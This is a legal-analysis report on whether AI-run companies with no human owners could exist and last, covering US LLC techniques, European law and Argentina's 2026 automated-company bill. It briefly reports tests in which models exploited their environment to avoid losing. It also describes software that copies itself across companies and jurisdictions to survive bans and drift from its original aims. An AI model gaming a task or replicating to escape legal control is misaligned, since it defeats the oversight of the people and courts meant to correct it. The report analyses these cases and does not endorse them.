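# AI-run companies with no human owners: whether they would last, and what would constrain them

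## What a company is, and what it means for one to have no human owner

An AI-run company with no human owner is a business in which software makes the decisions and no human has a claim on the profits or a vote on who is in charge. Both features have precedents. Trading firms have let programs buy and sell for them for years, and charitable foundations hold property and employ staff without belonging to anyone. The combination is less familiar, and it is unclear whether the law would allow such a company to exist or whether it could compete with human-owned companies. It is also unclear what would restrain it, since many of the rules that limit ordinary companies depend on someone with both a reason and a right to complain, often an owner.

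### The parts of an ordinary company

A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, list legal personality as one of five features that business corporations share across market economies. The others are limited liability, transferable shares, management under a board, and ownership by the people who put up the capital.

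Legal personality matters largely because it lets a company own assets separately from its shareholders. Shareholders cannot withdraw their portion at will, and their personal creditors cannot seize it, so the company carries on when one of its owners goes bankrupt. Armour and colleagues treat "legal personality" as a handy label for a bundle of rules about assets, authority and lawsuits, and they see no functional reason to infer other attributes of personhood from it. A law that let software run a company would not by itself make the software a person. The company would own the servers and owe the debts, just as it does under a human manager.

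Limited liability protects assets in the other direction, by letting creditors claim what the company owns but nothing that its shareholders own. If a company has $4,000 in the bank and $10,000 of debts, its creditors are left $6,000 short, while its shareholders lose only what they invested. Lenders and suppliers can allow for that risk in their terms, but a passer-by whom the company injures cannot. Armour and colleagues therefore doubt that companies need limited liability towards such victims, or that society gains from it.

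Shareholders of a large company rarely run it. They elect a board of directors, which hires managers, approves important decisions and watches the results. The managers make the day-to-day decisions. Armour and colleagues use "ownership" to mean two rights combined, the right to control the firm and the right to its net earnings. Economists call whoever has the right to the earnings the residual claimant, because that person gets what is left after the company has paid all its debts. Workers, lenders and suppliers receive sums that their contracts fix in advance or tie to some measure of performance. Fama and Jensen explain in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983) that the residual claimants take the difference between the company's income and these payments. If the company takes in $100,000 and owes $90,000, they gain $10,000. If it takes in $85,000, the $5,000 shortfall comes out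 of their stake first. The usual reason for giving them the votes is that they bear the result of every decision and no contract promises them a definite sum.

Agency cost is what people lose because those who manage on their behalf sometimes act against their wishes. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, divided it into three parts: what the owners spend on monitoring the manager, such as an auditor's fee; what the manager spends on guarantees of good conduct; and a "residual loss" that remains because the manager's decisions still differ from those that would serve the owners best. An office grander than the business needs is an example of residual loss. This definition assumes there is someone whose welfare can be used to measure the loss. In a company without owners, the residual loss to owners is zero by definition, though the manager may be just as wasteful. The concept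 still partly applies, because Jensen and Meckling also find agency costs in universities, mutual companies and any joint effort, even where nobody is clearly the principal. The manager of a company without owners could still let down its customers, lenders or founder, but they would lack the votes that owners can use to replace a manager.

The people who run large companies have long been different from the people who own them. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, classified the 200 largest American corporations by who controlled them, on a scale from complete ownership to control by management, and observed that ownership and control were separating. Fama and Jensen asked why such companies survive when their managers bear so little of the cost of their own mistakes. They answered that these companies divide the work, so that some people propose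 decisions and carry them out while others approve the decisions and check the results. In a small firm where one or two people have all the relevant knowledge, that division costs more than it saves, and the usual remedy is to make those people the owners. An ownerless company run by a single program would have neither safeguard by default, because the program is not a legal person and cannot hold shares, and there are no shareholders to elect a board that might check it.

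Firms without owners are not new. In a nonprofit corporation or a foundation, no person may hold both the right to control and the right to residual earnings, so Armour and colleagues reason that the firm has no owners. Some successful industrial firms take this form, but humans still sit on their boards. This report uses "ownerless" in a stricter sense, to mean that no human, directly or through other entities, holds the right to a company's profits or to vote on its control. This excludes the ordinary subsidiary, whose only shareholder is another company, because the chain of shareholdings above it normally ends in people.

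### Four cases that look alike

A small online storage company illustrates the differences. Software manages the company, which rents servers from larger providers and sells space on them to customers. The programmer Gregory Maxwell sketched such a business in his essay *StorJ* (2011). A customer would pay in bitcoin, a digital currency that works without banks, for at least a day's storage and one download. Each further day and each byte sent would draw on the customer's balance, and the program would delete a file if its balance stayed negative for too long. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, includes a similar automated service whose contracts promise customers only what the algorithms can deliver.

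Maxwell thought the AI of his day was too weak to find new server providers on its own, so his program would have bought that knowledge from people. The storage company is no longer a far-fetched example. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib point out in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that AI agents can now write and run code, move money and even run a cafe.

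In the mildest case, a company's software only advises. It forecasts demand and suggests a price, and a human manager accepts or rejects the suggestion, so a person makes the final choice even when the price turns out to be ruinous.

A company is AI-run but human-owned when software sets its prices and signs its server contracts, while human shareholders collect the profit and can replace the software if they dislike the results. One example is the "A-corp" that Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Humans would own it, AIs would run it, and a public record would identify the owners.

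If the last owner then leaves and the company goes on, the software still rents servers and sells space, but the surplus belongs to the company alone. The company can use it to buy more capacity or cut prices, or it can keep it. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, suggested in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that such a business might be able to charge less than its rivals because it would not need to make a profit.

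The final change replaces everyone the company deals with. Its customers are other companies' programs, AI-run firms supply its servers and credit, and it has no employees. Its contracts are just as binding as before, but no human is a party to any of them.

The question of whether AI-run companies without human owners would last is about the storage company after its last owner has gone. A company that also has no human customers, workers or creditors is an extreme version of the same case. Evidence about software that advises a manager or is accountable to shareholders is only indirectly relevant to either case, because a person who owns or runs the business can still step in.

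In practice, a company with owners can differ little from one without. Bayern, in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, asks what separates a company with no members from one with thousands of members who are powerless because they must act unanimously. Maxwell imagined a similar arrangement, in which users would technically own subsidiaries whose charters left them very little authority. Such owners could not redirect the software, but they might still have a claim on the money, which would give them a reason to care how the company behaves.

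A company without owners still has stakeholders, people with an interest in how it acts. The storage company holds its customers' files and owes rent to its server providers. It may pay a technician, and its servers may hum beside somebody's house. Maxwell expected that users and investors would keep their legal rights, and that suffering harm would often give a person standing, the right to bring a claim before a court. But these rights are narrower than an owner's. A customer can sue over lost files, but has no obvious ground to object if the company hoards its surplus or expands for no good reason. Even if every customer, worker and creditor is a machine or an AI-run company, the storage company may still have human neighbours, who may have no contract with it.

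### Three meanings of "stable"

Such a company could be stable in three senses. Legal persistence means it continues to exist as a legal entity. Economic survival means it stays solvent in competition. Goal stability means it keeps pursuing the same ends. A company can have any one of these without the other two.

If the storage company loses its customers and stops paying for servers, it loses the machines its own software runs on. It then has only legal persistence. It remains on the public register as a legal person, with debts and no activity, until someone dissolves it or the state removes it for unpaid fees.

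Maxwell's essay describes a program that could trade and survive economically without any legal form. An instance that earned enough would pay for a copy of itself on another hosting service, and might accept altered code for the copy. Some copies would price their storage more competitively than others, and successful ones would use their earnings to spread further. After many generations, the business might be flourishing with aims that the first program never had.

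A company can have goal stability and still fail. Bayern and colleagues describe a founder who does not trust people to manage an archive forever and instead commits money to software that will preserve the data. The software may always keep to that purpose, but if the cost of storage exceeds the money, the archive will still go bankrupt and a court may wind it up.

Commercial success does not secure a company's legal existence either. The LLC, or limited liability company, is a US form whose internal rules are set largely by private contract. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a uniform act. Bayern notes that under this act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members unless its contract sets a different rule. The storage company could therefore have to begin winding up after 90 days without members, even if it were making money.

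Arguments about competition can easily confuse having coherent goals with keeping the same goals over time, since both can be called stability. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect companies whose AI agents work at cross-purposes to exhaust their resources and dissolve, leaving those that have settled on stable goals. Competition may well weed out incoherent companies, but a company can be coherent at every moment and still drift a long way over ten years. Maxwell's program, for example, would improve by letting its copies change. Both accounts are thought experiments, and neither is based on evidence from real companies.

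Jensen and Meckling called it an error to treat organisations as persons with intentions, because what a firm does is the outcome of bargaining among many people who want different things. This is a good objection to loose talk about an ordinary company's goals, but it is weaker when one program makes every decision. The objective in the program's code, or the one it has actually learned, is then much closer to being the company's own.

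### How the question arose

Legal scholars imagined companies without owners well before software could have run one. In 1986 Meir Dan-Cohen described a corporation that buys back all of its own shares and so has no owner left. Bayern revived this thought experiment in 2014, arguing that some US states' laws already allowed an LLC to continue with no members and with software in charge. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the American law professor Lynn LoPucki warned that companies controlled solely by algorithms would prosper first in crime and other antisocial business. In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described an economy in which automated companies trade more and more with one another and gradually cease to serve people. On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "automated companies" run by AI agents. In August the leader of the governing bloc in the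 Senate announced that the bloc would seek to require these companies to have humans who answer for them, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*.

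## How a company could be left without owners under existing law

Bayern argues that a founder can use an LLC's operating agreement, the contract that sets its internal rules, to create a company without owners, although no American legislature set out to create such companies. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) divides the process into four steps, and Bayern's critics mainly dispute the last.

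### The four steps

The founder of the storage company first registers an LLC and becomes its only member. This is routine today, although lawyers once thought even a one-member company exploited a loophole.

The founder then has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever its software decides, subject to any conditions she writes in. When the program orders ten more servers, the agreement makes that order an act of the company. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz has suggested that contracts which defer to algorithms may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern answers that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that the founder can make hers as definite as she needs to. But his method requires that a court can verify what the software decided. That should be possible if a storage company logs every order, but it would be harder if two copies of the program gave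 conflicting instructions.

Next she transfers to the LLC whatever the software needs: the bitcoin balance, the server contracts and the copyright in the code. An LLC can own all of these, so the step is legally safe, though some server providers may insist on approving the transfer. Finally she withdraws from the LLC. The operating agreement stays in force, but no members remain to change it.

The software now has a working substitute for legal personhood, because it decides how the LLC uses its powers as a legal person. But the software has no rights of its own. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) quotes a standard summary of US agency law that calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a hacker deletes the storage program, only the LLC can sue. If the operating agreement provides for a newer program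 to take over, the old one has no claim to its former position. Bayern leaves constitutional rights aside as a separate question. Bayern (2021) describes the result as "a contract" acting as a legal entity, which is more accurate than calling the program a person.

A founder who withdraws does not automatically lose her claim to the company's money. Under the uniform LLC act, the default rule divides distributions equally "among members and dissociated members" (those who have left). As the only former member, the founder could be entitled to anything the company pays out. Bayern notes that the operating agreement can override this rule. If hers does not, the company would have no voting members but might still have a residual claimant, in which case it would not be ownerless in the sense used here.

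### Whether an LLC can outlive its last member

The uniform act dissolves a company after 90 "consecutive days during which the company has no members". An official comment confirms that this rule is only a default, as are the act's other dissolution rules except those on dissolution by a court or the state. The founder could therefore replace 90 days with 900 years or remove the limit, so the wording supports Bayern on this point.

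New York's statute gives Bayern's argument less support than the uniform act does. Under it, an LLC dissolves "at any time there are no members", with an exception that lasts "one hundred eighty days or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. The full clause gives the last member's legal representative this time to agree to continue the company and to supply a new member. Bayern treats the wording as permission to choose a different period. Section 18-801 of Delaware's LLC Act is similar, with a default of 90 days for finding a replacement. An agreement that set the period at a thousand years might comply with the words of either statute, but because both clauses cover a gap between owners, a court could more easily call it an abuse than under the uniform act.

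Bayern's main opponent on these points is the lawyer Matthew Scherer, author of *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). As Bayern quotes him, Scherer holds that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". He points to New York's definition of an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", which excludes a company with no members. The uniform act recognises LLCs managed by members and LLCs managed by managers, and Scherer doubts that a company run by software is either. He also argues that courts would reject the arrangement as absurd, because the law exists to order relations among human beings.

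The definitions are a weak basis for the objection. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute provides for periods without members. The uniform act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so every LLC falls into one category or the other. Bayern adds that the uniform act and Virginia's statute let people form an LLC before it has any members. Lawyers use this to create "shelf" companies, which they keep until a client needs one.

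But a shelf company is waiting for its first owner and normally does no business. It shows that a legal person can exist for a time without members, not that a legislature meant to let one trade that way forever. Bayern concedes this point. In a similar dispute over partnership law, Robert Hillman and Donald Weidner debated in 2012 whether a partnership, defined as an association of two or more persons, must dissolve when only one partner is left. They could not agree on how much the definition settled, even though Weidner had helped draft the uniform partnership act.

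Bayern responds to the concern about absurdity by pointing out that the law already accepts companies without members and decisions made by algorithms, and he sees no reason why combining them should be intolerable. One possible reason is that algorithmic management may be acceptable because an owner can replace the algorithm, and a company may be allowed to have no members because the gap is short or because people are still managing it. The storage company has neither safeguard.

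His other argument concerns timing. Nobody is likely to challenge the storage company on the day its founder leaves, and by the time somebody does, it may have carried out millions of transactions. Bayern imagines a robot-run LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, the house is worth $390,000 and the neighbours discover that a robot controls its owner. He asks whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money too, and what claim the neighbours would have.

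This is a good argument against undoing past deals, but dissolution does not undo them. As Bayern himself stresses, a dissolved company continues to exist while it pays its debts, settles its affairs and distributes what is left. A court could therefore order the storage company to return its customers' files and close, without treating anyone unfairly. The company is better protected by how few people have a reason to complain. Customers who can retrieve their files gain nothing from its dissolution, and neighbours may have no right to ask for it.

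Bayern cites no court ruling on an LLC that lost its members and left software in charge. Some other scholars share his view of the statutes. Gervais and Nay write that in some states an LLC can have no human owner, for example after all the partners have died. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, reports that several states have changed their laws to accommodate businesses run entirely by code. These changes make it harder to call software management absurd, but a legislature could allow such businesses and still expect them to have owners. The four-step method therefore rests on a plausible reading of the uniform act, but it is more doubtful under New York and Delaware law.

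### Two LLCs that own each other

The founder can avoid the argument about missing members by forming two LLCs, Storage A and Storage B. She gives both an operating agreement that defers to the software, has each admit the other as a member, and withdraws from both. Each LLC then has one member, the other LLC, so the 90-day period never begins. No human has a vote or a claim to profits at any level of ownership.

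Corporate statutes commonly prevent a subsidiary from voting its parent's shares, because directors could use those votes to stay in power. Bayern finds no such ban in the typical LLC statute, and notes that neither company would need to vote anyway. LoPucki wants to prevent companies like these, but accepts in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that the pair would satisfy the LLC statutes of nearly every US state. Bayern invented the technique and LoPucki is one of its sharpest critics, so their agreement is fairly good evidence of what the statutes permit.

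A judge who finds it absurd for one company to have no human behind it is unlikely to accept a pair of them. The companies also depend on each other. If Storage A is wound up and ceases to exist, Storage B loses its only member and the 90 days begin after all. Giving each company several members that also have no human owners would reduce this risk.

LoPucki extends the idea to corporations, which Bayern had ruled out because he thought they must have human directors. In LoPucki's version, a Delaware corporation has no board and its parent issues no shares. He tested part of this by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose charter gives management to an LLC instead of a board. Delaware's Secretary of State accepted the filing, but a court might not accept the arrangement. Issuing no shares is also risky because a Louisiana court held in 1989 that ownership may then depend on all the facts of the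 case. The founder's heirs or creditors might use that reasoning to claim the company. To prevent this, LoPucki proposes having a shell company act as founder, renounce any claim and then dissolve.

### Members who cannot act

If a state requires human members, the founder can make them powerless. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 strangers a small sum each to join the storage company, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. The founder pays 20 of them a little more to promise to vote against everything. That leaves at most 980 votes in favor, so no proposal can pass as long as the 20 keep their promises. A simpler version has four sympathetic members who must act unanimously and who promise not to interfere.

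Modern LLC law allows demanding voting rules, and the members would have few ways around them. Some statutes let a member ask a court to dissolve a deadlocked company, but judges rarely grant the request. A New York appeals court held in 2010 that the test is whether the company can still operate under its agreement and achieve its purpose. Under that test, a court would not dissolve a storage company whose software runs smoothly, however frustrated its members were.

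This arrangement is the least likely to be struck down, but it does not leave the company without owners. The members still have votes, even if they can never use them, and perhaps a claim to the profits. Four friends who must act unanimously could also all agree to change the arrangement. Bayern considers it much more fragile to keep the founder as the sole member, since by default she could rewrite the agreement at any time and take the company's gains.

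### Whether one state's permission is enough

Bayern's argument requires only one state to accept one of these techniques. Under the internal affairs doctrine, US courts govern a company's internal organisation by the law of the state where it was formed. The storage company could therefore form in the most permissive state and sell space in all the others. It would ordinarily have to register in each state where it does business, but Bayern says a company that fails to do so often faces little more than being unable to sue in that state's courts until it registers.

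The doctrine is well established, and the US Supreme Court endorsed its rationale in 1982. Another state could still apply its own consumer law to the storage company, tax its business there or hold it liable for lost files. Because the doctrine only determines which state's law applies, it also would not prevent Congress from requiring every company to have a human owner. Bayern's claim is therefore sound for disputes about membership, as long as Congress has not imposed such a requirement.

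### Britain, Germany and Switzerland

European company law makes it harder for the last person to leave. Bayern and colleagues found in 2017 that the closest British equivalent was the limited liability partnership (LLP), which also lets its members write most of their own rules. An LLP must have at least two members, but both can be companies, and they could agree that the LLP will act as its software decides. The LLP itself would then have no human members, although its corporate members would normally have human owners.

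A more daring plan has both members withdraw at the same moment. Under British law, a member who lets an LLP trade for more than six months with fewer than two members becomes personally liable for certain debts, but here no member remains to be liable. The LLP would not end automatically, though a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, even if it were solvent. It would also have no members to approve its accounts, as the law requires, and the registrar could strike it off if it kept failing to file them. Bayern and colleagues knew of no litigation over either plan and thought an LLP without members was unlikely to last.

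German lawyers have argued about companies without members since 1915. The German limited company, the GmbH, can lose its last member if it acquires all its own shares, or if its sole member dies and leaves the shares to the company. Lawyers call the result a *Keinmann-GmbH*, a "no-man" company. Some think any transaction that would create one is void. Max Hachenburg, who began the debate, thought the company could continue indefinitely. The prevailing view is that it can exist only for a transitional period before dissolution. Supporters of this view disagree about whether dissolution starts automatically or someone has a duty to start it.

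One traditional objection is that a company without members has no body capable of making decisions. Bayern and colleagues think software weakens this objection because software can decide. That only partly answers it, because even if software can choose between two server providers, German law must still recognise someone's authority to make that choice for the company, and it requires human directors. Another objection is that such a company would evade the law of foundations, which better software would not change. A founder who leaves may also remain liable. LoPucki quotes a German provision that makes shareholders liable to the company for damage if they knowingly leave its management to someone who is not allowed to be a director. It is unclear whether "someone" could include a program.

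Swiss law rejects the technique more firmly. A Swiss corporation may not hold all its own shares, because those shares would carry no votes and nobody could vote at the annual meeting. The same reasoning excludes circular ownership through subsidiaries, so Storage A and Storage B could not be Swiss corporations. Swiss limited companies face similar restrictions.

A Swiss foundation, by contrast, never has members. It can run a business if it serves a permitted purpose, and Bayern and colleagues believe that a storage service that benefits its users could qualify. Software that operated only for its own sake might not, since the foundation would have no beneficiaries. The foundation would also need a board, usually of at least three people, and a public authority would supervise it permanently. Unlike the American method, Swiss law gives other people oversight of a business that has no owners.

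### What could still end the company

Even if a court accepted the zero-member LLC, the company would have to deal with institutions that expect a person to be in charge. Banks would be an early obstacle, because a US Treasury rule that took effect in 2018 required them, when opening accounts for most kinds of company, to identify an individual with significant responsibility for running the company. The storage company has no such individual. It could take payment in bitcoin, as Maxwell proposed, but it could then buy only from suppliers who accept bitcoin or through intermediaries willing to convert it. The A-corp avoids this difficulty because Arbel (2026) ties the AI's actions to a human owner.

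Lawsuits are more dangerous. Suppose a customer sues over lost files and the software treats the court papers like any other message. In a federal case, the clerk must enter a default against a defendant who fails to respond, and the customer can then win without a trial. She could then seize the company's assets to collect the judgment. Bayern suggests programming the company to hire a lawyer when someone sues it, or keeping one on retainer who is authorised only to defend it. This seems workable while the company has money. The software would still have to decide whether to settle, and the retainer might run out just when the company was in trouble.

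The company must also pay fees and file reports. Both are easy to automate, but a mistake can go unnoticed for months if nobody reads the reminders. The uniform act lets the state dissolve an LLC that falls too far behind, and a court can dissolve one in certain circumstances. The operating agreement can change the 90-day rule, but it cannot remove these powers.

Dissolution would not end the company at once. Bayern notes that winding up can take years and that software could conceivably manage it. Winding up is meant to finish the company's business, however, so the storage company could return files, collect debts and defend lawsuits, but its authority to accept new customers would be doubtful. Bayern and colleagues acknowledge that using such rules to keep a company going indefinitely is a problem, because lawmakers meant them to be temporary.

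An AI-run company could also survive by copying itself. LoPucki points out that software can form further companies and put a copy of itself in charge of each, so that an order against one would not affect the others. He imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90 per cent chance of banning such companies, and says that a business with a copy in each could expect one to survive. One survivor is the average outcome, but if the ten decisions were independent, there would still be about a 35 per cent chance that all ten banned them, and a higher chance if governments followed one another's example. A surviving company would also be a different legal person, so it would not automatically take over the original's contracts or bank balance. Customers of the dissolved company would still have to recover their files from whatever remained of it.

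## Laws that would permit or forbid companies run by AI

Bayern's techniques rely on statutes whose drafters were not thinking of AI-run companies. Argentina's government has asked Congress for a law that explicitly mentions such companies. President Javier Milei described a more radical law than the one his government sent to the Senate, and in August 2026 his allies promised to make the bill stricter. The three versions differ mainly in which people an AI-run company would have to keep.

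### What Milei announced

In June 2026 Milei and Federico Sturzenegger, his minister for deregulation, presented the plan in the *Financial Times*. According to Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores*, they compared it to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, which they credited with introducing the limited liability company. They also wanted AI itself to remain unregulated. CNA quoted them describing companies without human employees, whose AI agents or robots would "exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments."

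The English law firm Trowers & Hamlins quotes a statement about ownership under Argentina's plan for AI-run companies: "Human shareholders may participate, but are not required." This could describe a company with no owners or, equally, an ordinary subsidiary owned by another company. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) used the first meaning, reporting that AI agents could own and operate a company "with no shareholders at all".

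### What the bill provides

The Justice Ministry signed the draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) on 28 May, the day before the government sent its bill to Congress. The draft would replace a 1972 companies law, and only a handful of its 277 articles concern AI. Its wording on automated companies matches El Cronista's account of the Senate's text in *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*.

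Article 14 defines an automated company as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents, "without requiring employees or human resources for its ordinary operation". Any existing type of company can fit this definition, and one that does must declare this in its charter and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for harm that its software causes. The article grants no privileges and imposes no further duties.

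This definition only concerns staff. Whether the company needs human owners or managers depends on the articles that apply to companies in general.

Article 1 requires "one or more persons" who contribute to the company, share its profits and bear its losses, so The Next Web's description of a company with no shareholders at all does not fit the text. But the person can be another company, and article 24 lets one single-member company be the member of another. The storage company could therefore have a holding company as its only member, and in that sense Milei's sentence is accurate. The chain of owners would normally end in people. A founder might try to avoid this by having companies own each other, as the two American LLCs do, and the articles on relations between companies do not expressly forbid it. This would still be risky, because article 3 lets a court disregard a company's separate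 personality if someone uses it to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, even without proof of intent to defraud.

The rules on management are stricter. Article 88 entrusts management to "one or more human or legal persons", and article 92 requires a legal person that becomes a manager to appoint one human to do the job permanently. Article 102 allows managers to use AI for operations and decisions, but they remain liable and must configure and supervise the system.

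Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that this text would have allowed boards made up of AI agents, according to iProfesional, but corporate lawyers told CNA that an automated company would need a human administrator. The lawyers' reading fits Articles 88 and 92 better, since software is neither a human nor a legal person.

Other articles of the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional draft give the computer scientists' reading some support. Under article 2, a company's charter can override any rule that is not mandatory, and courts must treat a rule as optional when in doubt. Under article 248, the general rules apply to a simplified joint-stock company, a form popular with start-ups, only where its charter does not provide otherwise. The founder of the storage company could choose that form, write a charter that puts software in charge, and argue that the charter overrides article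 88. A court could reply that article 102 assumes managers who can supervise a system and be liable for it, and that a program cannot be such a manager. The lawyers' reading is probably better, but the draft does not rule out AI boards as clearly as they suggested.

The bill also creates a separate type of company for the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. A DAO is a group whose members hold digital tokens and whose rules run at least partly as software, usually on a blockchain, a shared record that no single member controls. The draft requires more people to be identifiable in a DAO than in an automated company. Article 260 requires at least one human legal representative. The DAO must also keep every share linked to an identified holder, and it dissolves automatically if it registers a software change that removes this link. Ricardo Mihura Estrada, a former president of Bitcoin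 Argentina, told CNA that an industry built around anonymity would struggle with this requirement. The president's office replied that anonymous DAOs could keep operating outside the new regime, without its legal benefits.

A DAO's promoter, the person who signs its founding document, has unlimited liability, but only for the obligations of setting up and registering the company. The promoter's liability to outsiders ends once the company is registered and takes over those obligations. The Next Web cited the unlimited liability as its reason for counting the promoter among the humans who stand behind a DAO. The legal representative is liable only for deliberate harm, abuse of power, or breach of the law, the charter or instructions. If the storage company were a DAO and a software error destroyed a customer's files, the customer could claim against the company's assets but would usually have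 no claim against the promoter or the legal representative.

### The dispute over the bill

Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, objected that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. This is an argument against legal personhood for AI, which the bill does not grant.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari's objection is harder to answer. Ámbito reported that he described legal personhood as a master key that would let AI into financial, economic and political systems. Software in charge of a company can get this access through the company's legal personhood, without being a legal person itself. Harari also argued that human executives fear both bankruptcy and prison, while an AI could fear only bankruptcy. In support, he cited tests by the non-profit Palisade Research in which models from OpenAI and DeepSeek exploited their environment to change the result when they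 were about to lose a competitive task.

Those tests suggest that a model may break rules to avoid losing. They are weaker evidence about how software would run a company near insolvency, where it would face other safeguards and might have other aims. The bill's human managers could still go to prison for their own crimes, but this threat would do little if the software made a harmful decision that they neither ordered nor understood.

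Harari also used Milei's historical comparison against him, pointing out that the Dutch East India Company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. But that company had human directors and shareholders. The example shows how much harm a powerful company can do, but it is not evidence that human control prevents such harm.

Milei replied on social media that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because officials would be dealing with a named structure instead of hidden software. The label would help somewhat, since customers could see from the company's name that software runs it, and a regulator could search the register for the word "Automatizada".

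But a company could avoid the label by employing one person it needs for its ordinary operation. The Poder Ejecutivo Nacional draft also requires no special inspections of labelled companies, and article 2 prevents public registries from adding their own restrictions. The registry's file on each company would contain no accounts, so a regulator could find the storage company easily and still know little about what its software was doing. Matías Álvarez, the head of Argentina's anti-money-laundering agency, was more favourable at a Senate hearing. According to La Nación's *Senado*, he said the reform would give direct access for monitoring and tracing companies, although this applies to companies in general, not specifically to those run by AI.

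Many corporate lawyers thought both sides exaggerated how much the bill would change. Diego Duprat, who helped write it, told CNA that some automated companies already exist, such as supermarkets without cashiers. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a centre for corporate governance at the University of Delaware, considered the proposal bold but said it mostly recognised that a business might run "without any HR". He thought removing human agency completely would be too wild a first step.

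The lawyers are right about what article 14 does, but a label can attract business even if it changes few rules. Maria Gisele Cano, a corporate attorney in Buenos Aires province, received more than a dozen inquiries about the proposal from entrepreneurs in Argentina and abroad. Yonathan Arbel, who co-wrote the A-corp proposal, thought a welcoming legal environment could give Argentina a "huge competitive advantage", though he recommended digital identification for AI agents. In July the president's office knew of no company or investment commitment connected to the bill.

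The bill also leaves out four safeguards from the academic proposal that Ámbito identifies as its source. In that proposal, Emiliano Kargieman, head of the satellite company Satellogic, called for supervisory bodies, insurance, a committee of humans who would share liability, and a switch to turn the system off. His version would have changed company law more than the bill does, and it would have given an injured customer more people to hold responsible.

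### The changes promised in August

The Senate's committee on general legislation began work on the bill in late June and resumed on 11 August, when it invited Kargieman and other specialists, according to El Litoral's *El Senado retomó el debate por la reforma integral*. Ricardo Nissen, a former head of the national companies inspectorate, told senators that the bill's main purpose was to let business owners avoid all responsibility. According to La Prensa's *Senado* (2026), the committee would probably hold at least two more hearings before issuing its report.

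A narrower objection changed the government's position. Senators from blocs willing to negotiate did not want companies to hide responsibility behind a program or their own assets, El Cronista reported. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc, agreed to new wording requiring automated companies to have identifiable humans who are responsible, even if algorithms make some decisions. Sturzenegger reportedly accepted the change and helped draft it. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) also reported that the government had decided to amend the bill after the objections.

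The effect of the new wording depends on what "responsible" means. If it means only that the company must name a person who supervises the software, it mostly confirms articles 88, 92 and 102, but also closes the gap that a simplified company might exploit through its charter. If it means that this person must pay when the company cannot, it would change the bill considerably. If a company with $10,000 lost a customer's files worth $50,000, the customer could then pursue that person for the remaining $40,000. Reports of the new wording do not make clear which meaning the government intends.

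A separate bill in Argentina's lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, is more precise. It would require an automated company to always have a human compliance officer who lives in Argentina and answers for the lawful operation of its software. If the post stayed vacant for more than 30 days, limited liability would stop applying to obligations that arose during the vacancy, and the managers and shareholders who allowed the vacancy would become personally liable for them. Companies above a certain size or level of risk would also need insurance, and all automated companies would have to keep records that let an auditor reconstruct important decisions.

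The government's bill had not become law by early October 2026. El Día Online's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* reports that officials from two provinces complained at a later hearing that the bill intruded on provincial powers, and that the committee's chair called another session to finish hearing specialists. Ámbito still described the bill as in committee after OpenAI's training pause in late September. If the Senate approves the bill, the Chamber of Deputies must also vote on it. Under the original text, the law would take effect 180 days after publication, so it would not come into force before April 2027 even if it were approved immediately.

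### Directors, managers and personhood in the United States

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, section 141(b) of the General Corporation Law requires a board of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". Software therefore cannot be a director, though it may advise the directors or carry out their decisions.

The state's LLC statute has no equivalent rule for managers. It allows a "person" to manage an LLC and defines "person" to include companies as well as humans. Software does not fit the definition, but an LLC can have another LLC as its manager, and both operating agreements can leave decisions to a program. The founder of the storage company could therefore avoid the rule on directors by choosing an LLC. LoPucki's test filing for a corporation without a board suggests that even a corporation might avoid it.

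Wyoming came closer to what Milei described. A 2021 law let an LLC register as a DAO and choose to be "algorithmically managed", which placed management in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out agreed rules automatically. The law required the program to be updatable so that a company would not be stuck with faulty code. In 2022 the legislature removed the option of management by software alone, and management now belongs to the members, or to the members together with their smart contracts. The law was also designed for groups of token holders whose programs follow fixed rules, whereas an AI agent that chooses its own suppliers and prices has much more discretion.

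Several states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, in a statute that also denies personhood to animals and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah prohibited government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. A researcher told CNA that Utah is also one of the states that have created legal frameworks for businesses to experiment with AI. This doesn't conflict with Utah's ban, because a business can test an AI system without the system becoming a legal person.

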